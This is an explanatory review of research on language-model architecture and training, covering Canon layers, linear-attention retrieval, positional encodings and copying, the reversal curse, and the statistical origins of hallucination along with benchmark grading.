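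Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates and then trained every configuration at the best two or three. One run at 8 billion parameters costs about $100,000, so he varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. His plain 8-billion-parameter transformer was a strong baseline, scoring 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same number of tokens.

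In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, even when a word needs nothing more than a glance at its neighbour. A Canon layer adds a direct route from the three preceding tokens:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, each $w_j$ is a list of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For example, a text might contain "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and the network has to predict the next word. The causal mask blocks information from later positions from reaching the first "Ada". So the network has to copy information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace", where a later layer has to find it. A Canon layer does the copying without attention. Allen-Zhu put one at four places in every transformer layer, which added between 0.07% and 0.15% to the parameters.

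At every size, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks, by a small margin of 0.6 to 1.3 points. The saving in training is easier to interpret. The Canon model reached the plain model's final accuracy on MMLU with about 28% fewer tokens at 8 billion parameters and about 32% fewer at 3 billion. Allen-Zhu estimated these figures from whole training curves because MMLU accuracy changes by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next. The first implementation made each step about 13% slower, so the saving in training time was roughly 20%.

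The comparison changes two things at once, because the Canon models also applied the usual positional encoding to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions. The large runs don't test the two changes separately, so the gain can only be attributed to the combination.

Canon layers had shown no clear benefit in an earlier test with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for university research. Noise alone could explain this. If repeated runs of one design vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between single runs of two designs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and a design that is truly one point better would lose roughly one comparison in three. The later runs, which did show a gain, used at least ten times as many tokens and better text, and Allen-Zhu can't say which change made the gain visible. Finding no difference between two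 designs at small scale is therefore weak evidence that they are equal.

The plain transformer's lower scores are still a limit of scale in the usual sense, since the plain model with 3 billion parameters scored 62.3, while the Canon model with 1.3 billion scored 58.9.

### Linear models and a birth year 500 tokens back

The other 48 runs concern linear models. Like the linear layers of Kimi K3, they summarize the text in a memory of fixed size, so the cost per token doesn't grow with the length. In gated linear attention, the simplest of the three designs that Allen-Zhu tested, the memory is a grid of numbers $S_t$:

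$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

For each new token, the model multiplies the memory's old contents by a decay factor $\alpha_t$ and stores the token's value $v_t$ under its key $k_t$. It then reads from the memory with a query $q_t$. Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate design, first checks what the memory already returns for the key and writes only a correction. The third design is Mamba2.

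In their usual configurations, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention differ in more than the update rule. Gated DeltaNet's memory is 1.5 times as large, and it gives a larger share of its parameters to the recurrent part. Allen-Zhu made the memory sizes and the division of parameters equal, and Gated DeltaNet still scored higher on the benchmarks at every size. After he added Canon layers, which pass information between neighbouring tokens, to both designs, their scores were within 0.3 points of each other and their training curves nearly coincided. Gated DeltaNet's correction rule had apparently raised its scores mostly by passing information between neighbouring tokens too, which the comparison without Canon layers could not show.

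With Canon layers, both designs scored slightly higher than the transformers on the benchmark average. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five sentences such as "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for the birth year of the first person named. Guessing among the five years gives 20% accuracy. The table shows accuracy at 8 billion parameters.

| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Best linear model |
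|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% (with Canon) | 50.2% |

At 500 tokens the gap was much wider for small models, and the weakest linear model got only 72.5%. The linear models' memory is probably large enough, since each layer of the 8-billion-parameter models stores about a million numbers, and five names and years need very few of them. Allen-Zhu attributes the gap to learning, because the question comes last and a linear model has to learn in advance what is worth keeping, while a transformer keeps every token and can search them after reading the question. Common retrieval tests don't reveal this weakness because they hide an odd sentence about a "special magic number" in the text, which is easy to notice and keep.

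Larger models do better on this task. For Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers, accuracy at 2,000 tokens rose from 47.9% to 54.9% to 68.2% across the three sizes, and Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that training on ten trillion tokens would remove the problem. But at every size and every length from 500 to 4,000 tokens, the weaker transformer beat the best linear model. The architecture therefore determines how much training the skill takes. This is a good reason for designs such as Kimi K3 to keep some layers that search earlier tokens.

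Allen-Zhu also gave models the birth years of three people, named a new person born in the same year as each, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, or 25% after correcting for chance. Adding 500 unrelated tokens removed most of that advantage.

Claude Opus 4.5 linked two facts from its prompt without error in Greenblatt's tests, so the low scores in these runs do not show that transformers cannot link two facts in one pass. The 8-billion-parameter models lacked scale or suitable training text. Their low scores also make them useless for ranking designs on this skill, because models near chance score about the same even if one design could learn the skill better than another.

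### Small synthetic tasks as a substitute

Allen-Zhu concludes that researchers should compare designs on small artificial tasks. He devised five, in which the network follows a chain of links without writing the steps, finds everything that a given item depends on, memorizes invented biographies, computes nested arithmetic, or handles text with a nested grammar. Each training set contains many examples of intermediate difficulty so that networks with fewer than 100 million parameters learn the skill. One such run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while the 8-billion-parameter runs took about 40,000.

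The large runs confirmed three predictions from these tasks: Canon layers help transformers, gated linear attention catches up with Gated DeltaNet once both have Canon layers, and linear models retrieve poorly. A fourth prediction, that transformers learn faster than linear models to follow several links, remains untested at scale because none of the large models learned the two-hop task reliably.

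Allen-Zhu uses small tasks to rank two designs under equal conditions. Results on small tasks can be wrong about how well both designs will do and still put them in the right order. Altabaa and colleagues found that their small networks and the large pretrained models each solved tasks that the other failed, so a small network's failure is a poor guide to what a large pretrained model will fail at. Their data can't refute Allen-Zhu's claim, because they did not compare rival designs at both scales.

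The evidence for this claim is still limited to a handful of predictions by one researcher, who also used these tasks to help develop Canon layers. It would be more convincing if it included designs that other people invented, and some that do well on the small tasks but fail in large runs.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, give a reason to expect such failures. For each task, they replaced the transformer's non-linear functions, such as the one in the feed-forward part that suppresses negative numbers, with curves made of short straight segments, and let training adjust their shape. To avoid a curve that suited only one set of weights, they trained eight networks at once with a shared curve and adjusted the curve on examples that weren't used to train the weights. They then froze the curve and trained new networks from scratch.

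On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times as fast as a tuned standard transformer. On some tasks, the large differences between runs with different random starts disappeared. But when Teney and colleagues reused a curve optimized for one task on another, most of the gain disappeared, except between closely related tasks such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. Many networks with reused curves did worse than the standard transformer.

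The optimized designs gained much less on stories, Wikipedia text and computer code. The largest gain was 2.4 points of next-token accuracy, on a set of children's stories. These gains carried over from one kind of text to another. The standard transformer is thus close to a good compromise for language, and improving it for one algorithmic task may well make it worse at another. It is unclear whether this trade-off is avoidable, since Teney and colleagues never optimized one design for several tasks together, and their networks were tiny. Canon layers also came out of work on artificial tasks, yet at 8 billion parameters they improved results on 10 of the 13 standard benchmarks.

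### Position, copying and addition

Positional encoding is the easiest part of a transformer to exchange, and changing it can make a failure on long inputs disappear. Most current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which turns the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their positions. For one pair of entries and a turning speed $\beta$, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

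$$\big(R(i\beta)\,q\big) \cdot \big(R(j\beta)\,k\big) = q \cdot R\big((j-i)\beta\big)\,k$$

where $R$ is a rotation. The score depends only on the distance $j - i$, so it is easy for a head to learn "look five tokens back".

When a model copies a string of $n$ tokens, the token to copy lies about $n$ positions back, so the distance depends on the input's length. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that models partly rely on a shortcut, searching for an earlier place where the last few tokens were the same and copying what came next. This goes wrong on repetitive strings, where the same few tokens can be followed by different ones. In 0110110111, for example, 011 occurs three times, followed by 0, 0 and 1.

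GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all made mistakes when Wen and colleagues asked them to copy strings far shorter than their maximum input. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer or more repetitive, often to well below 50%. The tokenizer is an unlikely cause, because the strings used symbols that each model's tokenizer keeps apart. A lack of expressivity is also an unlikely cause. Wen and colleagues proved that one layer with a positional encoding based only on distance can't copy all binary strings of up to five symbols, but that two layers with rotary encoding can copy strings up to a length that grows with the size of the weights.

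Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, and a line break starts a new row. If the input is on one line and the copy on another, the columns of a token and its copy differ only by a fixed shift, whatever the string's length. Wen and colleagues pretrained models of the Qwen3 design on ordinary text with each encoding, keeping everything else the same, then trained the models further to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the share of test strings copied without error.

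| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary, 350 million parameters | 97.2% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotary, 1.4 billion | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D, 350 million | 97.4% | 69.2% | 33.4% | 2.4% |
| 2D, 1.4 billion | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

Quadrupling both the parameters and the pretraining text barely improved the copying of long strings with rotary encoding, but improved it a great deal with the 2D version. The two larger models did about equally well on common-sense questions, so the gain in copying came with little loss there. Individual figures are less certain. A hybrid of the two encodings copied 57.8% of the 2,000-token strings at 350 million parameters, 11.4% at 730 million and 73.6% at 1.4 billion, which suggests that single runs vary a lot.

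The failure also meets the usual test for an architectural limit, since it persists as the model grows and goes away when the design changes. But it comes from the rotary encoding, and the two-layer proof shows that transformers can copy, so the difficulty is in learning to do it. There is good evidence, for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, that transformers with rotary encoding rarely learn to copy long repetitive strings.

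The same idea works for addition. Hanseul Cho and colleagues gave digits with the same place value the same position number, so the units digits of both summands and the answer shared a position. Their networks trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 200 digits. With ordinary rotary encoding, the small networks of Altabaa and colleagues learned binary addition only for short inputs. Their accuracy on longer inputs varied widely between random initializations and improved with more examples. Both results suggest that a solution for longer inputs exists but that training does not reliably find it.

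Other changes help for reasons that depend less on the architecture. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) keeps the encoding's formula but replaces the position numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with randomly drawn fractional ones. When models had to copy, reverse or sort inputs longer than those in training, ordinary numbering gave almost no correct answers, and random numbering gave some. This could be called a change in training as much as a change in architecture.

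No position encoding is best in every setting. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that leaving out the encoding works best on longer inputs, but in Wen and colleagues' tests, networks without any encoding failed on longer strings, as networks with rotary encoding did. Teney and colleagues found that a standard transformer trained to copy up to 10 tokens failed completely on longer strings. ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, helped for slightly longer strings, and optimizing the non-linear functions helped further. Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 configurations and also found none that was best overall. Allen-Zhu leaves length generalization out of his five tasks because it depends on the random initialization and the order of training, and because encodings built for long inputs can do worse at ordinary lengths.

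### Finding a fact in a long input

Errors on long inputs have three possible explanations. Attention may be spread too thinly over many tokens, the position encoding may not work at distances that were rare in training, or the training text may contain too few long passages. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini et al., 2026) provides the most useful evidence on the question because it varies the architecture and the amount of long training text separately.

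They pretrained 26 transformers of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens. They then adjusted the rotary encoding for longer distances and trained each model on another 10 billion tokens of passages up to 64,000 tokens long. The designs differed in four choices that developers of well-known open models have made for good reasons:

- Rescaling queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them makes training more stable. (Some designs also move another rescaling step to after each part of a layer.)
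- Letting several heads share the same keys and values saves memory.
- Limiting three out of four layers to the last 4,096 tokens also saves memory.
- Pretraining on passages of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 is faster.

Before the long-passage training, all 26 models scored about the same on ordinary benchmarks. Afterwards, their scores on HELMET, a set of tests with long inputs, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens, so the worst design scored 47% lower than the best. Rescaling and its placement lowered scores the most on their own, by about 4 to 6 points. The other choices had small effects alone but larger ones in combination. Limiting layers to recent tokens lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without shared keys and by about 9 in models with them. How many of the four choices a design made explained about two thirds of the variation between models.

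More long text didn't make up for a bad design. Bertsch and colleagues trained three of the designs on 1, 10 or 50 billion tokens of long passages. All three improved, but the worst design after 50 billion tokens still scored lower than the Llama design after one billion. Two designs also kept the same order through two trillion tokens of pretraining. Within this range, the shortage of long examples lowers every model's score but doesn't explain why some score so much lower than others.

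It is less clear how the design causes the errors. Rescaling may keep the relevant token's score from rising far enough above the scores of the many other tokens. Bertsch and colleagues did find that models with rescaling attended less to a sentence they had to retrieve, but this attention was only slightly related to the models' test scores.

The encoding matters most when the input is longer than anything in training. Allen-Zhu's transformers were trained on passages of 4,096 tokens. With 5,000 unrelated tokens between the birth years, the plain ones answered at most 2.6% of the questions correctly, and those with Canon layers and the reduced rotary encoding answered between 26.7% and 70.2%. Because he changed both at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the encoding alone. At 2,000 tokens, which is within the training length, the plain transformer with 8 billion parameters answered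 more than 97% correctly, so competition between tokens hardly hurt a simple look-up at that distance.

HELMET's tests are harder than a single look-up, and the best of the 26 designs scored only 56.4. It already avoided all or nearly all of the four harmful choices, so the points it lost may be due to its size, its further training or the remaining parts of its design.

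## Changing the training data or the training objective

Researchers can also test whether a failure comes from the architecture by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the training. They can change the text that the network reads, or the objective, meaning what it has to predict and how its errors count. If the failure goes away, the architecture did not cause it alone. For example, Lake and Baroni's transformer nearly always failed on commands like "jump twice", but nearly always succeeded after a different kind of training. If the failure stays, researchers learn less, because some other training might have worked. The architecture can't always stay fixed, because some objectives require the network to look at later words, which means removing the causal mask.

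### Facts learned in one direction

Researchers have applied this check most often to the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". They made up facts about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, with each fact in 30 wordings. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description always came first. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts can be reversed.

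When the question followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.1% and 0%, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. A GPT-3 with 1/500 as many parameters failed in the same way. The gap was smaller for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Tom Cruise as her son.

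Next-token prediction makes this unsurprising. From the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the network practises predicting the description after reading the name. It gets no practice at predicting the name after reading the description. In a transformer with one layer, you can write the stored knowledge as a table $Y$, where $Y_{B,A}$ is how strongly reading token A supports B as the next token. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, calculated how the loss $L$ on the text "A B" depends on this table:

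$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -\beta_A\,(1 - p(B)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,B}} = 0$$

Here $\beta_A$ is the attention weight on A and $p(B)$ is the probability the network gives to B. Because of the minus sign, training raises $Y_{B,A}$ until the network is nearly certain of B. The reverse question depends on $Y_{A,B}$, which training does not change. A real network has many layers, and many facts share its weights, so this explains the failure but does not prove that it must happen.

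This problem does not arise when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 reverses such facts well. Both the name and the description are in the input, so attention can find the description and pick up the name that goes with it.

### Reversal in recent models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact had a direct question, whose answer comes after the thing it asks about in the source text, and a reverse question, whose answer comes before it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the article up to that point. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones about facts it had stored. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points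 to 2. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any model, and were easier for nine of the 13.

That is far better than GPT-4's result on celebrities, although the tests differ. It doesn't show that GPT-5 can infer the reverse of a fact, because the web often states well-known facts in both orders and GPT-5 may have learned both from the text. Only tests on new facts can settle this, and models still show the reversal curse in those tests. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from 2023. Without written reasoning, it failed on the reversed questions even with 16 attempts at each. Jeon and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, a 2026 model with 4 billion parameters, on one direction of a set of parent–child facts. It scored 99% in that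 direction and 3% in the other.

Written reasoning helps a model get from a description to a name indirectly, by checking the names it remembers. Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Gemini to reason about the facts it had stored, then asked it who had swum with the mythical Kraken. It went through the names it could remember, recalled what each person was known for, and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and a mystery writer. Each step goes from name to description, the direction in which the model learned the facts. The method works only if the model comes up with the right name and then recognises it, and it does neither reliably. Accuracy on a single attempt was low, and well below the same model's accuracy with the facts in its prompt. The experiment also had only 120 names to go through.

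### Repairs, and what each one changes

The most direct fix, which leaves the architecture unchanged, is to train the network on the text backwards as well as forwards. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the words but kept names intact, which turns the earlier example into "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". This doubles the number of training tokens. Models trained in both directions did better than standard models on ordinary tests when given the same text, and far better on reversal when given the same computing power. Golovneva and colleagues argue that adding more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and even trillions of tokens will contain many of them in only one order.

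A second repair hides part of the sentence and trains the network to fill it in. BERT-style models do this with attention in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares that with a version that keeps the causal mask. Each training example in this version is the sentence with a gap in it, followed by the complete sentence. When the network predicts the name at the start of the complete sentence, the description from the gapped copy is already in its context. This trains the reverse direction while the network still processes text from left to right.

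The training data contained many facts in both orders and some in one order only, with their reversals held back. On the invented celebrities, ordinary training gave close to 0% on the held-back reversals, the gapped sentences gave 45.0%, and the BERT model gave 86.4%. On comparisons between nonsense words, the gapped sentences gave 16.7% and the BERT model 60.2%. The two models differ in size and pretraining as well as in the mask, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to two-way attention. But the gapped sentences raised the score on the celebrities from near zero to 45% without changing the architecture, which shows that the architecture alone doesn't cause the failure.

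Masked diffusion models take the same idea further. They start with every token hidden and fill in the text over several passes, with no causal mask. Jeon and colleagues trained two of them and several ordinary models on facts stated in only one direction. The table gives accuracy in the trained and reversed directions for parent–child facts and for T-REx, a collection of more varied facts.

| Model | Type | Parent–child, trained | Reversed | T-REx, trained | Reversed |
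|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 76.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left to right | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 0% |

Jeon and colleagues point out that the masking objective doesn't fully explain why diffusion models can answer reversed questions, though it usually gets the credit. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the network to recover A from a B on its right, whereas the reverse question has B on the left. The skill carries over only if the stored link between the two tokens doesn't depend on their positions. In the original transformer it does, because the network adds the position to the token's own vector. Rotary encoding and ALiBi use position only when comparing queries with keys. In one-layer diffusion models on strings of ten tokens,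 reversed accuracy was 11.5% with learned absolute positions, 43.1% with rotary encoding and 99.8% with ALiBi, while accuracy in the trained direction was at least 98% for all three. In these experiments, how much the new objective helped with reversal depended on the position encoding, which is part of the architecture.

Two-way attention doesn't completely remove the problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites analyses that attribute the remaining failures to causes including names split into fragments and unbalanced data.

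One way to reduce the reversal curse is to add training sentences that contain no information. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on facts about 100 invented couples, such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". They added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model never saw the names in reverse order, with Bob before Alice. When asked for the name of Bob's wife, it was right about half the time, compared with never when it was trained only on the facts.

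The repair is fragile, though. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not improve reversal, and the model often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Changing the weight decay alone moved accuracy between 12% and 55%. Name length had the largest effect, with accuracy close to 100% when each name was a one-token number and about 10% when names took three tokens.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, similarly found that standard transformers learned to reverse facts with no special data when a single vector represented each person in place of a name made of tokens. The models had seen other facts in both directions during training and generalized the rule. With ordinary names they failed. Wang and Sun suspect that the network represents a person differently when it reads the name than when it is about to write it, as Balesni and colleagues did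 for two-hop questions. Wang and Sun's remedy changes the design so that the network predicts the representation of a person instead of the name. It worked, though less well with more layers or with more people sharing a first or last name.

### Whether this is a cure

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested which part of the masking matters. They masked words in the same sentences as before but never the first entity, so the network never had to predict it. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts where they could run this test. The same explanation may apply to a result from October 2026. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) trained small diffusion models on parent–child facts. Without training examples that ask for the child, the models stayed below 3% on such questions.

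Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the repaired networks' internal vectors for a fact and for its reverse. The two vectors were far apart, in some cases as far as those of two unrelated facts, whereas they should be close together if the network had stored a single fact it could use in both directions. A simple classifier also couldn't tell whether the change from one vector to another led to the fact's reverse or to some other fact. The researchers conclude that the repaired models keep a separate entry for each direction. The classifier could only detect linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible.

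If the only goal is right answers, two entries for each fact are enough, one in each direction. Seo and Lim show an easy way to get the second. Their teacher models could rarely name a parent's child, but they could judge how likely the parent's name was after "Paulina Rubio's parent is". So for each parent, they had the teachers score a list of candidate children in that direction and used the highest-scoring child as the training answer. On the 1,390 questions in their main test, 90.7% of these answers were right, compared with 75.2% for the best untuned method that scored the children in the direction of the question. Small models trained on the two sets of answers got 78.0% and 63.3% of the questions right, respectively.

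Storing a fact separately in each direction is a poor substitute for learning it as a person does. A person who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film also learns who directed it, without being taught the fact again in reverse. Masked objectives still train the network on both directions of every fact. The identity bridge comes closer to a solution because the network never trains on getting from Bob to Alice, but it succeeds only half the time, in a test with 100 couples and short names.

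Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the reversal curse to both the transformer's way of storing facts and next-token prediction, and the evidence supports a joint cause of this kind. The curse was equally severe at 350 million and 175 billion parameters, and two-way attention reduces it. Those two findings alone would classify it as architectural. But different training also reduces it in an unchanged transformer, so the design makes the failure likely but not inevitable.

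### A few thousand sentences of grammar

Some gaps in what a model has learned exist simply because the examples are rare. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* using BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical patterns. Each item is a pair of slightly different sentences, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

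Researchers trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text. It did worse than guessing on nine grammatical patterns. One concerns the word "ever", which is acceptable in "Only the guests whom Ann invited ever complained" but not in "The guests whom only Ann invited ever complained". For each pattern, they trained a new model with 1% of the web text replaced by stories, articles and other text that another language model had written to contain the pattern. This provided about 3,000 relevant sentences. As a control, they replaced 1% with synthetic text that targeted no particular pattern.

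Accuracy rose by between 12 and 49 points on eight of the nine patterns. The control text had no such effect. Accuracy on the "ever" pattern rose from 20.9% to 69.4%, and on sentences like "It's himself that Robert criticized" it rose from 37.2% to 78.9%. Most of the latter gain came with a dose of 0.01%, or about 30 sentences. Overall benchmark scores mostly held steady or rose slightly.

Three patterns stayed below 50%, although two of them had improved. The third, which requires the model to choose "The actors who met Ann blamed themselves" over "blamed herself", did not improve at any dose. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the nearby noun "Ann" distracts the model, and think this pattern may need many more examples. Even the successes are partial, since a score of 69.4% is only 39% after correcting for chance. The results are also noisy, since the "ever" pattern scored 41.9% with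 a dose of 0.01% and 31.0% with ten times as much.

Larger models trained on ordinary text have overcome some of these weaknesses but not others. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, gets 63.8% on the "ever" pattern and 49.6% on the "himself" pattern, where the small model with targeted data got 78.9%. The comparison favors the small model because the added sentences followed the same templates as the test. Still, it shows that a very small transformer can learn the construction, so the 70-billion-parameter model's failure there is not a limit of the architecture. Nobody has yet trained a model of that size on the targeted sentences.

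### Invented answers

When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2023 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proves that errors of this kind follow from the statistics of learning from text.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday comes up only once. By I. J. Good and Alan Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements of this kind would concern people who are not in the sample at all. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, therefore has to put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never read. It can't work out these dates, so nearly all the ones it gives will be wrong.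 The proof shows that, for facts with no pattern behind them, a calibrated model invents answers at a rate of at least roughly the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The bound doesn't cover facts that come up often or follow a rule, such as sums.

In September 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues went further in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compared producing a true statement with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Take a test that is half true statements and half random false ones, and call a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this goes wrong at a rate $e$, the model's own statements are wrong at a rate of at least

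$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibrated. With 10% mistakes on the test, a hundred false statements for every true one and perfect calibration, at least 19% of what the model produces is wrong.

Both results are about pretraining, and neither implies that a finished chatbot must make things up. A chatbot can answer "I don't know", though it is then no longer calibrated in this sense. The 2025 paper argues that chatbots seldom do this because of how people grade them. Nearly all the popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of a test's 1,000 questions and has a 20%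 chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it scores 680 on average and gives 320 wrong answers. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 400, it scores 600 with no wrong answers and ranks lower.

The remedy they propose is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and take off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability $p$ then earns on average

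$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs one point, the 20% guess is worth −0.6, and the guessing model in the example drops to 360 points while the honest one keeps its 600.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" does not test whether training a model under its proposed scoring rule makes it invent less. The best evidence comes from a comparison that OpenAI published alongside the paper, using SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%. So o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI doesn't say what else differed between the models, but the gap is hard to explain except by how it trained them to behave when unsure.

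Invented answers aren't specific to transformers, though people often say they are built into the architecture. Neither theorem involves attention or layers, and both would hold for a recurrent network or any other system that learns to match the frequencies of a text. Mohsin and colleagues' diagonalization argument also applies to every design. A poor design can add errors of its own, which the 2025 paper allows for. For example, a model that sees only the last two words can't choose between "out of her mind" and "out of his mind". But replacing a transformer with another good predictor wouldn't make invented birthdays any less common.

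Calderon and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact only if it usually got all four versions of the question right, two direct and two reverse. In February 2026, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, still failed this standard on 11% to 12% of the Wikipedia facts when they wrote out their reasoning, and on about a quarter to a third when they didn't. Fewer than 5% of all responses were partly right, evasive or impossible to grade, so the models mostly gave wrong answers instead of declining. The instructions asked only for a short answer, which may have made the models less likely to say they didn't know.

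GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, so the statistics of rare facts explain few of their errors. Most of the errors came from failing to retrieve a stored fact. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but without reasoning it could retrieve only 63.3% and 84.6%, respectively. Size helps mainly with storage. Between 1 and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 models failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, while the share they stored but could not retrieve grew. By reasoning in writing, the reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not give directly.

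## Comparing with the brain: separate networks for language and reasoning

Changing one part of a network at a time is slow and expensive. Some cognitive scientists instead argue about the design by comparing it with the human brain, which handles language and reasoning in separate networks. A transformer, by contrast, repeats the same kind of layer from bottom to top. If reasoning depends on separate networks, language models may need something like them before they reason as people do. This argument assumes that transformers lack such a division and that reasoning requires it, and both assumptions need checking.

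### Four networks

Neuroscientists find a brain network by comparing activity during two tasks that differ, as far as possible, in only one respect. To find the language network, they scan people while they read sentences, then lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the network, which lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes these areas as strongly interconnected and selective for language, whether heard or read. These areas do not respond reliably when the same people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or listen to music.

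The multiple demand network, in frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain, responds to many kinds of demanding tasks, and responds more strongly when they are harder. Mathematics, logic and code all engage it. Patients with more damage to this network do worse on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The theory of mind network responds when people work out what someone else believes or wants. Researchers locate it by comparing responses to stories about a person with a false belief and stories about a photograph that shows an outdated scene. Both involve something that no longer matches the world, but only the first kind involves a mind. In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues reported a fourth network, for intuitive physics, the ability to judge how objects will behave. Its boundary is less settled, and some researchers attribute physical reasoning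 to the multiple demand network.

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs, so researchers also study people with brain damage. Global aphasia, usually the result of a stroke, leaves a person almost unable to speak or understand speech. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations.

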